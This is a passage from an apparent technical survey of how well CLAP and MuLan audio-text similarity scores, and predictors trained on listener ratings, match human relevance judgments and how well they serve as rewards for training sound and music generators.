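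All these tests change the meaning of a text and keep most of its words. Selvakumar, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Do Audio-Language Models Understand Linguistic Variations?*, did the opposite. They had a language model paraphrase the captions of five retrieval benchmarks, and people who checked 100 of the results rated them 4.89 out of 5 on average. In one example, a person who talks and then imitates "a couple of meow sounds" becomes an individual who speaks and then mimics "some cat meows". (Even this approved paraphrase loses the count.)

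Paraphrasing captions reduced how often LAION-CLAP ranked the right clip in its top ten on all five benchmarks. The drop was small on AudioCaps, from 97.8% to 95.9%, and larger on Clotho, from 52.0% to 44.0%. Selvakumar and colleagues then replaced only some of the words in AudioCaps captions with synonyms and measured how often the right clip ranked first. That rate fell from 65.5% to 62.0% with synonyms for qualities such as "steady", and to 50.2% with synonyms for the sounds themselves. Synonyms for qualities had a smaller effect partly because only about a fifth of the captions mention any qualities.

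The score thus changes with the choice of noun but hardly at all with "before", "after" and "no". When used as a reward, it can rank the same clips differently for two prompts with the same meaning. The retrieval tests probably don't measure how large this effect is in training, because they rank recordings of many different scenes, while a reward ranks several attempts at one scene.

### Training on altered captions

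Most attempts to fix CLAP use *hard negatives*, which are wrong captions or clips that closely resemble the right ones. Hard negatives add comparisons to the loss that ordinary batches lack.

Yuan and colleagues made theirs for T-CLAP in two ways. They joined ESC-50 sounds into 50,000 ten-second clips, with captions from templates such as "X followed by Y", and reversed the template to get the wrong caption. For AudioCaps and Clotho, a language model rewrote the captions with the events in a different order. For a clip vector a, its caption t and the reordered caption t′, the added loss is

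−log [ exp(a · t) / ( exp(a · t) + exp(a · t′) ) ]

T-CLAP's loss term falls as a clip's similarity to its true caption rises above its similarity to the reordered one. The term compares two captions for one clip, but a reward compares clips for one caption, and T-CLAP improved less at comparing clips. It chose correctly between a joined clip and its reversal 72.0% of the time, up from 53.2% for the LAION model, compared with 87% when choosing between captions.

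Yuan and colleagues also used T-CLAP to encode prompts for AudioLDM, a diffusion generator. Listeners rated the order of events in the resulting audio at 3.8 on average, compared with 2.8 when LAION-CLAP encoded the prompts. The text vectors had therefore gained information about order that a generator could use, but the experiment didn't test T-CLAP as a scorer.

Ghosh and colleagues trained CompA-CLAP in two extra stages. In the first, they had GPT-4 write three wrong captions per clip by reordering events, changing the preposition or swapping which source makes which sound. In the second, they made about 251,000 clips, each by joining or overlaying up to four short recordings. Each clip had several correct captions, some covering only part of the scene, and several wrong ones.

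The group score on CompA-order rose to 33.9%, from 5.5% for LAION-CLAP in the same paper. Not all of that gain came from the hard negatives, because Ghosh and colleagues started from their own version of CLAP, which used a different text encoder and somewhat different data and already scored 11.5%. Either stage alone raised that score to about 20% or 21%, and the two together raised it to 33.9%.

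The extra training stages barely improved the attribute score. The starting model had a group score of 14.8%, and CompA-CLAP reached 15.1%, which is still below chance. Nearly all of CompA-CLAP's advantage over LAION-CLAP on this test was already present before training with hard negatives.

The gains on order are also uneven. CompA-CLAP's group score was 63.8% when one sound was speech and the other an animal, but 10.1% when both came from people, as with speech and a sneeze. It was 58.2% for pairs that are common in the training data, such as a woman speaking and music, but 6.2% for a rarer pair, a video game sound and a plop. A score used as a reward would have to handle these rarer and more similar sounds whenever a prompt asked for them.

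Sinha, Migozzi and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Enhancement of Contrastive Audio-Language Models*, used less data and retrained only about a tenth of CLAP's weights. Their method, TeminAL, first teaches the model to distinguish one sound from two, using joined ESC-50 clips. It then adds versions with the sounds reversed or overlaid, and these serve as hard negatives on both the text and the audio side. (Their finished model is also named T-CLAP but has no connection with Yuan and colleagues' model.)

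Their results show that the repairs carry over only partly to new wording. On a task about the order of two sounds, the original CLAP scored 33.3%, CompA-CLAP 54.5% and TeminAL 54.6%. On a task with prompts unlike those in training, the scores were 26.0%, 36.8% and 32.5%. TeminAL's lead over the original therefore shrank from 21.3 points to 6.5, and CompA-CLAP's from 21.2 to 10.8. Ghosh and colleagues also report that CompA-CLAP does worse with prepositions it didn't see in training. In Selvakumar and colleagues' tests, paraphrasing lowered CompA-CLAP's scores by about ten points on two of the five benchmarks, more than it lowered LAION-CLAP's. T-CLAP's own order tests reuse its training methods, so they don't show whether its repair carries over to new wording.

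Selvakumar and colleagues trained RobustCLAP to be less sensitive to wording by placing paraphrases near the original caption and its clip. Replacing the words for sounds with synonyms lowered its AudioCaps results by 3 points, compared with 15 for LAION-CLAP. Some of the training paraphrases keep a caption's vocabulary and change only its structure. Training on them could interfere with teaching a model event order, which requires separating captions that have the same words in a different arrangement. A scorer that handles both paraphrases and event order would probably need both kinds of training example, but none of these papers tests the combination.

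### Missing data and pooled vectors

A similarity score could miss the order of sounds because training never required the model to learn it or because the model's design discards it. Wu, Nieto and colleagues separated these causes by changing the data and the design independently. They made 50,000 new examples by joining pairs of AudioCaps recordings, with "before" or "after" linking the captions. Each word appeared in fewer than 1% of captions in the original training data.

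The new examples raised the Transformer variant's score on the before-and-after test from 55% to 68%. The original design stayed at 51%. Its audio encoder averages or otherwise pools its output over time before the final layers, which discards the order of events, and more training data can't restore it.

The Transformer variant also ends in a single vector of the same length as the original's. One vector can therefore represent the order of two sounds, as long as some part of the network compares different moments before the model combines them. T-CLAP supports this, because it learned to distinguish many reversed captions while keeping LAION-CLAP's encoders. Much of LAION-CLAP's failure on two-sound order therefore comes from its training. The Transformer variant's gain on order came with worse retrieval. After training on the new examples, it found the right AudioCaps clip in its top ten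 73.0% of the time, compared with 79.0% for the original design.

Longer sequences may still be hard to represent in a single vector. Two sounds have 2 possible orders, three have 6 and four have 24, and the vector also has to represent what the sounds are. CompA-CLAP was trained on clips with up to four sounds, but CompA-order tests only two.

A text vector can in principle express negation by pointing away from the unwanted sound. Kuan and Lee tried this without retraining by subtracting 0.2 times the vector for the unwanted sound from the vector for the whole text. For a given prompt, this ranks clips by their score on the full text minus 0.2 times their score on the unwanted sound alone. In the ESC-50 pairs, where the wrong clip led by 0.018 on text containing "with no Y", the subtraction would put the right clip first only if the wrong clip led by more than 0.09 on the text "Y" alone.

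The subtraction helped CLAP little. Multiple-choice accuracy for the LAION and M2D-CLAP models rose by 0.1 to 3.5 points on AudioCaps and changed by −0.7 to +1.6 points on Clotho, while WAVE-7B gained 10 to 11 points. Subtracting more made retrieval worse. With a weight of 1 instead of 0.2, one LAION checkpoint ranked the right clip in its top five only 36.8% of the time, down from 61.8%. The vectors for sounds that occur together evidently overlap, so removing the thunder also removes some of the rain. The method also requires identifying the sound the prompt excludes, which takes a separate step for free-form prompts.

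It is harder to say how much accuracy is lost by compressing the clip into a single vector before comparing it with the prompt. The best audio-language judge in Kuan and colleagues' tests, which processes the clip and prompt together, had a group score of 45.8% on CompA-order, compared with 33.9% for CompA-CLAP. But the judge is also a much larger model trained on far more data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compression.

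## Agreement between similarity scores and listeners' relevance ratings

Tests such as CompA use clips that differ in one chosen respect, but a reward has to rank whatever a generator produces. The most direct evidence of this ability comes from people who listened to generated clips and rated how well each matched its prompt.

### The rating sets

Most of this evidence for sound comes from five collections. Two, RELATE and BATON, appeared in earlier sections. The third comes from a competition to predict listeners' ratings, which Okamoto, Takizawa and colleagues describe in *XACLE Challenge 2026*. The fourth is the set of ratings behind *PAM* (2024), which proposes an automatic measure of audio quality. Other researchers now use those ratings as a benchmark. The fifth, the Clotho set, is named after its source of captions and comes from *AudioBERTScore* (2025), which compares generated clips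 with reference recordings.

| Set | Prompts | Generators | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| RELATE | AudioCaps captions | AudioLDM, AudioLDM 2, Tango, Tango 2 | 0–10 |
| XACLE | AudioCaps captions, with new captions for the test set | The same four, AudioGen, TangoFlux, Stable Audio, Make-An-Audio 2 | 0–10 |
| PAM | AudioCaps captions | Several | 1–5 |
| Clotho | Clotho captions | Several | 1–5 |
| BATON | Written by GPT-4 from AudioCaps sound labels | Tango | Match, no match or skip |

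For RELATE, Kanamori and colleagues told listeners that a 10 meant an exact match, an 8 a few minor discrepancies, a 5 several, and a 2 significant ones. Each session included recordings deliberately paired with the wrong text. For the training set, they excluded listeners who gave these recordings an average of 2 or more, and for the test set the limit was 1. That left about 3.5 ratings per clip in the training set and 3 in the test set. Each text has an original recording and two clips from different generators.

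XACLE is larger, with 13,500 clips and four ratings each. In its training and validation data, every text has three clips, all rated by the same listeners. A strict listener therefore lowers the average ratings of all three clips rather than favoring one over another.

BATON is the closest of the five to the task a reward performs, because all its clips come from one generator and many share a prompt. Liao and colleagues generated five clips for each of 962 prompts and had annotators label just over half of the clips. The annotators skipped 15.5% of the clips when judging whether two sounds were present but only 2.8% when judging the order of three, so it was often hard to tell whether a synthetic noise was the requested sound.

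### How far listeners agree with each other

Listeners disagree, which limits how well any scorer can match their average rating. *Cottage* (Lin, Hsu et al., 2026), a paper on an audio-language judge, reports an intraclass correlation of 0.449 for the relevance ratings in RELATE and 0.435 for those in XACLE. This is roughly the correlation to expect between two listeners who rate the same clips. Averaging all of a clip's ratings raises the reliability to 0.762 and 0.755, respectively.

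The highest Pearson correlation a scorer could be expected to reach is the square root of that reliability, about 0.87 for both sets. This limit applies even to a scorer that gives every clip exactly the average rating of an unlimited number of listeners. With only three ratings per clip, as in RELATE's test set, the same formula gives a limit of 0.84.

A scorer can also be compared with one additional listener. With an intraclass correlation of 0.449, a single listener's ratings should correlate at about 0.56 with the average of three others. A scorer that correlates at 0.45 therefore predicts that average somewhat worse than one listener would, and is far below the ceiling.

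These figures pool clips from all prompts. Clips of the same prompt usually differ less, so listeners probably agree less about how to rank them, and the ceiling for that task would be lower. Lin and colleagues also found that relevance ratings in both sets are heavily skewed towards the maximum. The ratings therefore give little information about which of the many clips near the maximum is better.

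### Correlations by checkpoint

Kuan and colleagues compared the five LAION-CLAP checkpoints on two of the sets. The figures are Pearson correlations.

| Checkpoint's training data | RELATE | PAM |
|---|---|---|
| 630K | 0.448 | 0.472 |
| 630K + AudioSet | 0.442 | 0.384 |
| Music + AudioSet | 0.379 | 0.436 |
| Music + speech | 0.395 | 0.463 |
| Music + speech + AudioSet | 0.369 | 0.435 |

The checkpoint trained only on LAION-Audio-630K has the highest correlation with ratings on both sets. Adding AudioSet to its training data makes almost no difference on RELATE but gives the lowest correlation of the five on PAM. Even the best score on RELATE accounts for only a fifth of the variation in ratings (0.448² = 0.20).

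Lin and colleagues tested LAION-CLAP on four of the sets and found correlations of 0.437 on RELATE, 0.493 on PAM, 0.472 on XACLE and 0.396 on Clotho. Across these and Kuan and colleagues' results, CLAPScore's correlation with listeners' ratings ranges from about 0.37 to 0.49.

Other groups got much lower figures, even on the same ratings. These are Spearman correlations on RELATE:

| Source | LAION-CLAP | Microsoft's CLAP |
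|---|---|---|
| Suzuki and colleagues | 0.183 | 0.152 |
| Takano and colleagues | 0.280 | 0.278 |
| Kanamori and colleagues | 0.351 | 0.181 |
| Lin and colleagues | 0.411 | – |
| Kuan and colleagues | 0.351–0.432 | – |

*ELSA* (Suzuki, Tokura and colleagues, 2026), a paper on scoring sounds separately, reports the lowest figures. Results differ by up to 0.25 between groups, compared with 0.08 among the five checkpoints that Kuan and colleagues tested. Besides how Takano and colleagues treated listeners and negative scores, described earlier, one visible cause is that Kanamori and colleagues used only half of the test set. Suzuki and colleagues converted all audio to 16,000 samples a second, which removes everything above 8,000 Hz. That probably isn't the main reason for their low result, because XACLE distributes its clips at the same rate and CLAPScore does comparatively well there.

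A new scorer can therefore look much better than CLAPScore partly because its developers computed CLAPScore with a weak checkpoint. A scorer that beats the baseline by 0.1 in one paper may be no better than CLAPScore with a well-chosen checkpoint in another.

### What the figures imply for clips of one prompt

If the scores and ratings of clips for one prompt followed a bivariate normal distribution with correlation r, choosing the clip with the highest score would capture, on average, a fraction r of the gain from choosing the clip listeners rate highest, regardless of the number of clips. A correlation of 0.45 would capture a little under half of that gain. But 0.45 is the correlation across all prompts, and the correlation within a prompt could be higher or lower. Kuan and colleagues tested same-prompt comparisons directly, using pairs from RELATE whose ratings differ by more than two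 points and pairs from BATON with one accepted and one rejected clip.

| Checkpoint's training data | RELATE pairs | BATON pairs, two sounds | BATON pairs, three sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 630K | 71.0% | 69.0% | 61.9% |
| 630K + AudioSet | 75.2% | 64.6% | 57.5% |
| Music + AudioSet | 76.0% | 65.8% | 60.0% |
| Music + speech | 71.0% | 66.2% | 56.8% |
| Music + speech + AudioSet | 69.8% | 64.7% | 58.0% |

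When a scorer labels preference pairs for DPO, each mislabeled pair trains the generator in the wrong direction. If all pairs had equal influence, a scorer that is right 76% of the time would have 52% of the net effect of a perfect one (76 − 24), and one that is right 70% of the time would have 40%. On BATON's three-sound prompts, the net effect would be only 14% to 24%. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring of several clips should make the labels more accurate, since a large gap in score is usually more reliable than a small one. The RELATE figures are still optimistic because that test leaves out close pairs.

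BATON's annotators judged the order of sounds only for three-sound prompts. CLAPScore's poor accuracy on these prompts is consistent with its results on CompA, and its few correct judgments may come from clips that lack a sound altogether.

Kuan and colleagues also measured how well a score separates accepted from rejected clips across all of BATON's prompts. They used the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen accepted clip scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. For two-sound prompts, the AUC is between 0.53 and 0.58, where guessing would give 0.5. The same checkpoints do clearly better when the two clips being compared come from the same two-sound prompt. This fits the earlier point that CLAPScore levels depend on the kind of sound, because comparing clips from one prompt removes that difference. A single cut-off, such as keeping every clip above 0.4, would therefore be a poor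 filter for two-sound clips, even though the score has some value for ranking them. For three-sound prompts, the AUC is 0.54 to 0.63, and comparing within a prompt brings no consistent improvement.

### Where agreement is worst

Combining several generators in one test makes CLAPScore look better than it would on the output of one. Takano and colleagues calculated LAION-CLAP's Spearman correlation separately for each source of audio in RELATE:

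| Source of the clips | LAION-CLAP | Human-CLAP |
|---|---|---|
| AudioLDM | 0.288 | 0.589 |
| AudioLDM 2 | 0.332 | 0.538 |
| Tango | 0.178 | 0.425 |
| Tango 2 | 0.144 | 0.310 |
| All generated clips | 0.338 | 0.583 |
| Original recordings | 0.201 | 0.358 |

(Human-CLAP is the paper's own model, described below.) LAION-CLAP's correlation is higher over all generated clips than for any single generator. Part of the overall correlation must come from scoring better generators higher, which is useful for a leaderboard but not for a reward that has to distinguish between clips from the same generator. The correlation is lowest for Tango 2. If that generator's clips are mostly good, their ratings cover a narrow range, and any scorer will correlate less with them. The same would happen as a generator improved during training, making the reward less informative.

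Agreement also depends on the kind of sound. Kanamori and colleagues grouped the clips by AudioSet's top-level categories, which can overlap, and calculated Spearman correlations within each category.

| Category | LAION-CLAP | Microsoft's CLAP | RELATE predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-ambiguous sounds | 0.452 | 0.339 | 0.447 |
| Animal | 0.438 | 0.254 | 0.411 |
| Human sounds | 0.349 | 0.181 | 0.435 |
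| Speech | 0.339 | 0.174 | 0.445 |
| Channel, environment and background | 0.338 | 0.170 | 0.462 |
| Natural sounds | 0.311 | 0.232 | 0.353 |
| Sounds of things | 0.266 | 0.126 | 0.380 |
| Music | 0.186 | 0.310 | 0.599 |

LAION-CLAP's scores agree least with listeners' ratings on music and next least on "sounds of things", a category that includes vehicles, tools and alarms. For the prompt with the dog and the car, its score would probably be a better guide to the dog than to the car. Microsoft's model does worst on sounds of things and second best on music.

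The last column shows results for a predictor that Kanamori and colleagues trained on listeners' ratings. Its advantage is by far the largest on music. They suggest that listeners recognize music easily and tend to rate it highly. A model trained on ratings can learn this tendency, but CLAP's training includes nothing like it. If so, part of the gain reflects how people use the rating scale and has little to do with whether the music fits its prompt.

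### Human-CLAP

In Takano and colleagues' scatter plot, LAION-CLAP scores are only loosely related to listeners' ratings. The typical error is about 2.6 points on the ten-point scale (the square root of their mean squared error). They suspected that the training captions were part of the cause, because ordinary CLAP training treats every caption as a perfect match for its audio. They therefore continued training the model on 1,925 rated clips from RELATE.

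With a_i for a clip's average rating divided by ten and s_i for its similarity score, the best version of their loss is

L = 0.1 · L_w + (1/N) Σ_i | a_i − max(s_i, 0) |

L_w is CLAP's contrastive loss with each pair weighted by a_i, so that badly matched pairs count for less. The second term moves the score towards the rating. In the invented example from the first section, the clip with no car was rated 2 and scored 0.45, and the clip with one bark was rated 6 and scored 0.35. Each score is 0.25 away from the rating divided by 10. Training would lower the first clip's score and raise the second's until they were in the right order, and L_w would give the second clip three times the weight of the first.

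The Spearman correlation on RELATE's test clips rose from 0.280 to 0.457. Most of the gain came from the second term, which reached 0.453 alone, while the weighted contrastive loss alone reached 0.383. In the scatter plots, the model trained without the contrastive loss gives clips higher scores overall and has trouble giving low scores to clips that listeners rated close to zero. A reward needs to score such clips low so that training moves away from them.

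Human-CLAP's test captions were new, but the test clips came from the same four generators as the training clips. Suzuki and colleagues also measured the model's Spearman correlation with other sets of ratings. It was 0.329 on Clotho, compared with 0.247 for LAION-CLAP, and 0.267 on PAM's sound clips, compared with 0.221. On PAM's separate music ratings, however, it was only 0.091, compared with 0.341 for LAION-CLAP. Training on fewer than two thousand clips of everyday sound had apparently weakened the model's ability to score music.

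Suzuki and colleagues also used RELATE's separate ratings for the presence and order of sounds. Human-CLAP's Kendall correlation with the presence ratings was 0.207, up from 0.129 for LAION-CLAP. Its correlation with the order ratings was 0.101, almost the same as LAION-CLAP's 0.102. Learning from overall relevance ratings thus made the score more sensitive to missing sounds but no more sensitive to order. This may be because many prompts state no order, so the relevance ratings contain little information about it, and because the model still averages each clip into a single vector.

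### Predictors trained from ratings alone

Kanamori and colleagues' RELATE predictor uses BYOL-A and RoBERTa instead of CLAP. BYOL-A, which was trained on audio without captions, turns the clip into a sequence of vectors, and RoBERTa turns the text into one vector. The predictor attaches the text vector to each audio vector and passes the result through a recurrent network, which processes the sequence in both directions and outputs a rating. A third input identifies the listener, so the model can account for some people rating more strictly than others. At test time, it predicts the rating of an average listener.

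One part of the loss penalizes errors of at least 1.25 points in the predicted rating. The other penalizes errors in the predicted difference between two clips' ratings. Both parts give more weight to ratings that are rare in the data, to counter the surplus of high ones.

Unlike CLAPScore, this design processes the text and audio together and keeps track of time, but its Spearman correlation was only 0.383, compared with 0.351 for LAION-CLAP on the same clips. Kuan and colleagues' best checkpoint reached 0.432 on the full test set without training on any ratings. A few thousand rated clips are apparently too few to teach a model how words relate to sounds, and CLAP has already learned much of that from its training captions.

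### The XACLE entries

The XACLE competition supports this explanation. The organizers' baseline, which had the same design as the RELATE predictor, reached a Spearman correlation of 0.335 on the test set, lower than the 0.398 that Lin and colleagues found for plain CLAPScore. Eighteen teams submitted 48 systems, 34 of which used encoders from the CLAP family. The top five teams scored between 0.614 and 0.640.

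The winning system reached a Pearson correlation of 0.687. If listeners agree as much on the test set as they reportedly do across XACLE as a whole, a single listener would reach about 0.57 against the average of four others. On this measure, the best predictors do better than one listener but remain well below the ceiling of 0.87. Large models were not necessary, since the number of parameters was only weakly related to the result and the second-placed team predicted the rating with support vector regression, a much older and simpler method than a neural network.

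The system that Takano and Yoshida (2026) describe in *SPO-CLAPScore* placed sixth, with 0.614. It keeps CLAP's cosine score but changes the ratings it learns from. For each listener, it subtracts that person's average rating and divides by their standard deviation, so an 8 from someone who usually gives 9s becomes a negative number. Takano and Yoshida also removed unreliable listeners. One training clip had ratings of 0, 8, 9 and 10, and the zero lowers the average from 9 to 6.75. They flagged any rating more than five points from every other rating of the same clip, and dropped listeners with more than 20% of their ratings flagged.

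A model trained on unstandardized ratings did worse on every measure, with a Spearman correlation of 0.541 on the validation set. The benefit of standardizing for a reward is less clear. The same people rated all three clips for each prompt, so a strict or generous listener hardly affects which clip has the best average. Standardizing matters most when comparing clips from different prompts, which neither DPO nor GRPO does.

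The third-placed system, described in *The TMU System for the XACLE Challenge* (Tsutsumi, Tanaka and Shiota, 2026), connects an audio encoder to a small language model that takes the prompt and audio together and outputs a score. The team first trained it to write captions. They then used a version of CLAP already adjusted to XACLE's ratings to score about a million audio-text pairs, some deliberately mismatched, and trained their model to reproduce CLAP's ranking. Finally, they trained it on the 7,500 clips with human ratings.

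| Training | Spearman correlation, validation set |
|---|---|
| Human ratings only | 0.574 |
| Captions, then CLAP's scores | 0.598 |
| CLAP's scores, then human ratings | 0.669 |
| All three stages | 0.674 |
| The CLAP teacher | 0.602 |

The student model roughly equaled its teacher after learning from the teacher's scores and outperformed it after training on the ratings. Tsutsumi and colleagues attribute this advantage to the language-model design, but the student also had a different audio encoder and a loss that rewards correct ranking. Captioning contributed almost nothing, and extra human ratings cannot be the reason because the teacher was trained on the same ones.

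Their combined system reached 0.632 on the test set, but its ratings had a mean squared error of 9.6, compared with about 3 for the other leading teams. It learned only to rank clips, so its scores are not on the same scale as the listeners' ratings. This doesn't matter for DPO or GRPO, since neither depends on the scale.

Different CLAP models also seem to make different mistakes. *Stacking Complementary CLAP Embeddings for Improving Text-Audio Alignment Correspondence Scoring* trained predictors on the fixed outputs of various encoders. Combining several CLAP models reached 0.593 on XACLE, compared with 0.552 for the best single one. Features from models trained only on audio or on speech recognition did not consistently improve ranking. The gain from combining CLAP models also gives some support for checking a reward with a CLAP model from another family.

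All of these results are correlations across clips from many prompts. The competition did not rank systems by how well they order the three clips for a single prompt, although its training and validation data would allow that test.

### Generators the predictor hasn't heard

XACLE's training and test clips come from the same eight generators. In *Investigation of Generalization to Unseen Audio Generation Models*, Okamoto, Tonami and colleagues (2026) tested the competition's baseline on generators it had not been trained on. They divided the eight into two groups of four and trained the baseline on one group at a time, using 2,000 clips each time. Group A was AudioLDM, Tango 2, AudioGen and Stable Audio. Group B was AudioLDM 2, Tango, Make-An-Audio 2 and TangoFlux.

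| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.339 | 0.144 |
| B | 0.210 | 0.393 |

On group B's clips, the predictor's Spearman correlation was 0.393 when it was trained on the same generators and 0.144 when it was trained on the other generators. Judging by the Kendall correlations, it ordered about 63% of pairs of clips correctly in the first case and about 55% in the second.

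This is probably because generators leave recognizable traces in their audio. A small classifier using the predictor's audio features picked the right generator out of four for about 93% of clips. If one generator in the training data tends to get high ratings, a predictor can do fairly well by recognizing its sound and relying less on the prompt, but this fails on generators that weren't in the training data.

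Okamoto, Tonami and colleagues tried to remove the traces by adding a classifier that predicts the generator and reversing its training signal, which pushes the audio encoder towards features that make the generator harder to identify. The best results on unseen generators rose only to 0.161 and 0.241, and in one of the two groups the generator became easier to identify than before. They tested only the baseline, so the leading XACLE systems, most of which build on CLAP, may agree better with listeners on unseen generators. Human-CLAP's small gains on PAM and Clotho suggest that this agreement would still fall considerably.

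When a predictor is used as a reward, all the clips in a group come from one generator. A shortcut based on identifying the generator therefore adds about the same amount to every score and cannot help to rank the clips, so the predictor's published correlation overstates its value as a reward from the first training step. Each update then changes the generator, and after enough updates its clips may differ from the predictor's training data as much as a different model's clips would. The generator can also drift towards the acoustic traces that the predictor associates with high ratings, which would raise the reward without adding any missing sounds.

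Liao and colleagues largely avoided the second problem in BATON. They trained their reward model on annotated Tango clips, used it to score more clips from the same unmodified Tango, and then fine-tuned the generator on the results without sampling from it again. GRPO draws new clips from the current generator at every step, so a predictor trained on ratings would need new ratings during training to keep its training data similar to the clips it scores. Plain CLAPScore is not trained on ratings of particular generators' clips, so it lacks this specific weakness, but its low correlation on Tango 2's clips shows that its accuracy also depends on the generator.

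## Similarity scores for musical style, as measure and as reward

LAION-CLAP agreed with listeners less on music than on any other category of sound in RELATE. The music prompts came from AudioCaps, where music is just another sound that the clip should contain. A prompt for a music generator describes the music itself, usually in several respects.

### What a music prompt asks for

In *MusicRL*, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) tested a music generator on 101 prompts. Nearly all name a genre, an instrument or a type of voice, and many add a mood. They describe tempo with words such as "slow" and "fast" but never in beats per minute, and none specifies a key. Some are for one part of a song, such as an intro or a chorus. Many give the instruments different roles, as in "A rock-steady intro with trumpets providing the backing to a gentle guitar".

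Genre and mood should suit a similarity score best. They usually last for the whole piece, so any ten seconds contain evidence of them, and averaging over several windows loses little. The tags and playlist titles in MuLan's training data also mostly describe genre and mood. An instrument that plays throughout should be almost as easy to score, but one that enters only for a short solo poses the same problem as a short bark in a long clip. Structure is the hardest to score, because averaging over separate segments discards their order.

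For other properties, the score depends on whether the text vector matches what the audio vector contains. Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026), in *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, trained small models to predict acoustic properties from CLAP's audio vectors alone. The models recovered reverberation, loudness, relative pitch and the balance of high and low frequencies in recordings ranging from noise and speech to full music mixes. Martel and colleagues did not test tempo. A similarity score can use this information only if the words for a property move the text vector in the same direction as the property moves the audio vector. They showed this for reverberation in a qualitative test. The direction for pitch varied with the kind of audio, so a single word such as "high-pitched" probably doesn't match it for every kind.

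In *Don't CLAP*, Cheng and Lerch ran a musical counterpart of CompA's attribute test. They took captions of real recordings and swapped one property between two instruments: their timbre, their roles as lead and accompaniment, or their order of entry. In the rock-steady prompt, for example, a swap would have the guitar backing the trumpets. None of the four contrastive models they tested reliably distinguished the true caption from the swapped one. A reward with this weakness can favor clips with trumpets and a guitar, but it does little to train the generator to make the right one lead.

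Some of these properties have more direct tests. Wang and colleagues check tempo with a beat tracker, key with a key detector, and instruments with an instrument tagger. They use CLAP only for the caption as a whole.

### Agreement with human ratings of text-music match

In *MusicEval* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 14 teachers and students from music conservatories rated 2,748 clips made by 31 models. Each clip had five raters, who scored its overall musical impression and its match with the text from 1 to 5. The prompts cover only pop and classical music, which the raters knew better than genres such as hip-hop or metal.

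Liu and colleagues then trained a predictor on top of CLAP. On new clips, its Spearman correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.633 for musical impression but only 0.443 for text match, even though CLAP was originally trained to match audio with text. *The AudioMOS Challenge 2025* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the same data. This predictor was the baseline and finished last. Most of the nine teams also found text match harder to predict than musical quality. The competition ranked entries by how well they ordered whole generators, so its results are weak evidence of how well the entries would rank clips generated from the same prompt.

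Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) left MusicEval's text-match ratings out of *CMI-RewardBench* because they found mismatches among the audio files, file names and prompts. If some clips come with the wrong prompt, a predictor will seem worse at judging text match than it is, which could explain part of the gap between 0.443 and 0.633.

Their benchmark uses two other sets of human judgments. One is the music part of PAM, with ratings of 500 clips for 100 prompts. The other is CMI-Pref, a new set in which an annotator heard two clips for the same prompt and chose the better match. Its test split has 125 pairs with only a text prompt and 125 with text and lyrics. (The other half adds a reference recording, which CLAP scores cannot take into account.)

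| Scorer | PAM music (Spearman) | CMI-Pref, text only | CMI-Pref, text and lyrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-CLAP, default checkpoint | 0.452 | 60.8% | 64.0% |
| LAION-CLAP, music checkpoint | 0.288 | 67.2% | 73.6% |
| MuQ-MuLan | 0.474 | 64.8% | 68.0% |
| CLaMP 3 | 0.301 | 63.2% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.591 | 67.2% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.418 | 71.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.537 | 67.2% | 60.8% |
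| CMI-RM | 0.432 | 67.6% | 72.8% |

The first four rows are similarity scores and the next three are audio-language models used as judges. CMI-RM is Ma and colleagues' own reward model. They trained it first on 110,000 pairs labeled by Qwen3-Omni and then on human judgments, including CMI-Pref's training split.

With 125 pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about four points, so most differences within a column could be due to chance. On text-only prompts, neither the judges nor the trained reward model is clearly better than the music version of CLAP. All of them are also closer to human performance than a comparison with 100% would imply, because three more annotators who repeated the whole CMI-Pref test agreed with the original choices about text match only 75% of the time.

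The default CLAP checkpoint does much better on PAM, while the music checkpoint does better on CMI-Pref. One possible reason is that PAM's correlation mixes clips from many prompts, while CMI-Pref compares clips of the same prompt, as happens when CLAP is used as a reward. But the sets also differ in clip length. PAM's clips last about six seconds, while CMI-Pref's average a minute or more, which is far longer than CLAP's input window.

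In the large survey reported in *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (2025), the music-trained CLAP checkpoint came closer than any other metric tested to people's judgments of how well the music matched the text. The survey's prompts combined common tags from a music collection, so they mostly described the properties that a similarity score should capture best. *MR-FlowDPO* (2025) uses the same checkpoint as its text reward to match elements such as genre.

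None of these collections has separate ratings for genre, mood, instruments, tempo or structure, so a scorer that picks the better match in 67% of pairs might be judging almost entirely by genre. The swapped captions in *Don't CLAP* do test roles and order of entry, and the similarity scores fail that test.

### MusicRL and the MuLan reward

MuLan itself is missing from these comparisons because Google hasn't released it. The main evidence on MuLan as a reward still comes from MusicRL, a 2024 project in which Cideron and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained *MusicLM*'s generator with three rewards.

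The first reward is the MuLan score, averaged over three 10-second segments because MusicLM generates 30-second clips. MuLan also encodes the prompt for MusicLM, so any detail that MuLan's text vector leaves out, such as which instrument accompanies which, is missing from both MusicLM's input and the reward.

The second reward estimates acoustic quality, using a model trained on ratings by people told to ignore musicality and judge only the sound. The third is based on the choices of users of a public MusicLM demo, which made two 20-second clips for each prompt and let users award a trophy to the one they preferred. Users had no instructions about what to listen for. Cideron and colleagues dropped cases in which the user hadn't played both clips, then trained a model on the remaining 300,000 pairs to predict which clip the user preferred.

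Reinforcement learning then needed only prompts. These included sentences that a language model wrote about 150,000 popular songs, captions and tags from MusicCaps, and the users' own prompts. For each clip, training raises

(1 − α) Σ_t log π(a_t) · (R − V_t) − α Σ_t D_t

where π(a_t) is the probability that the generator gave to the t-th audio token and R is the reward for the finished clip. V_t is a second network's forecast of that reward from the tokens so far. A clip that beats the forecast becomes more likely, and one that falls short becomes less likely, so the forecast does the job of the group average in GRPO. D_t measures how far the generator's predictions have moved from those of the original MusicLM, and α sets the penalty for this.

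| Model | Reward | MuLan score | Estimated quality (1–5) | Listeners' average rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusicLM | None | 0.58 | 3.5 | 3.07 |
| MusicRL-Quality | Quality | 0.61 | 4.6 | Not tested |
| MusicRL-MuLan | MuLan | 0.71 | 4.1 | Not tested |
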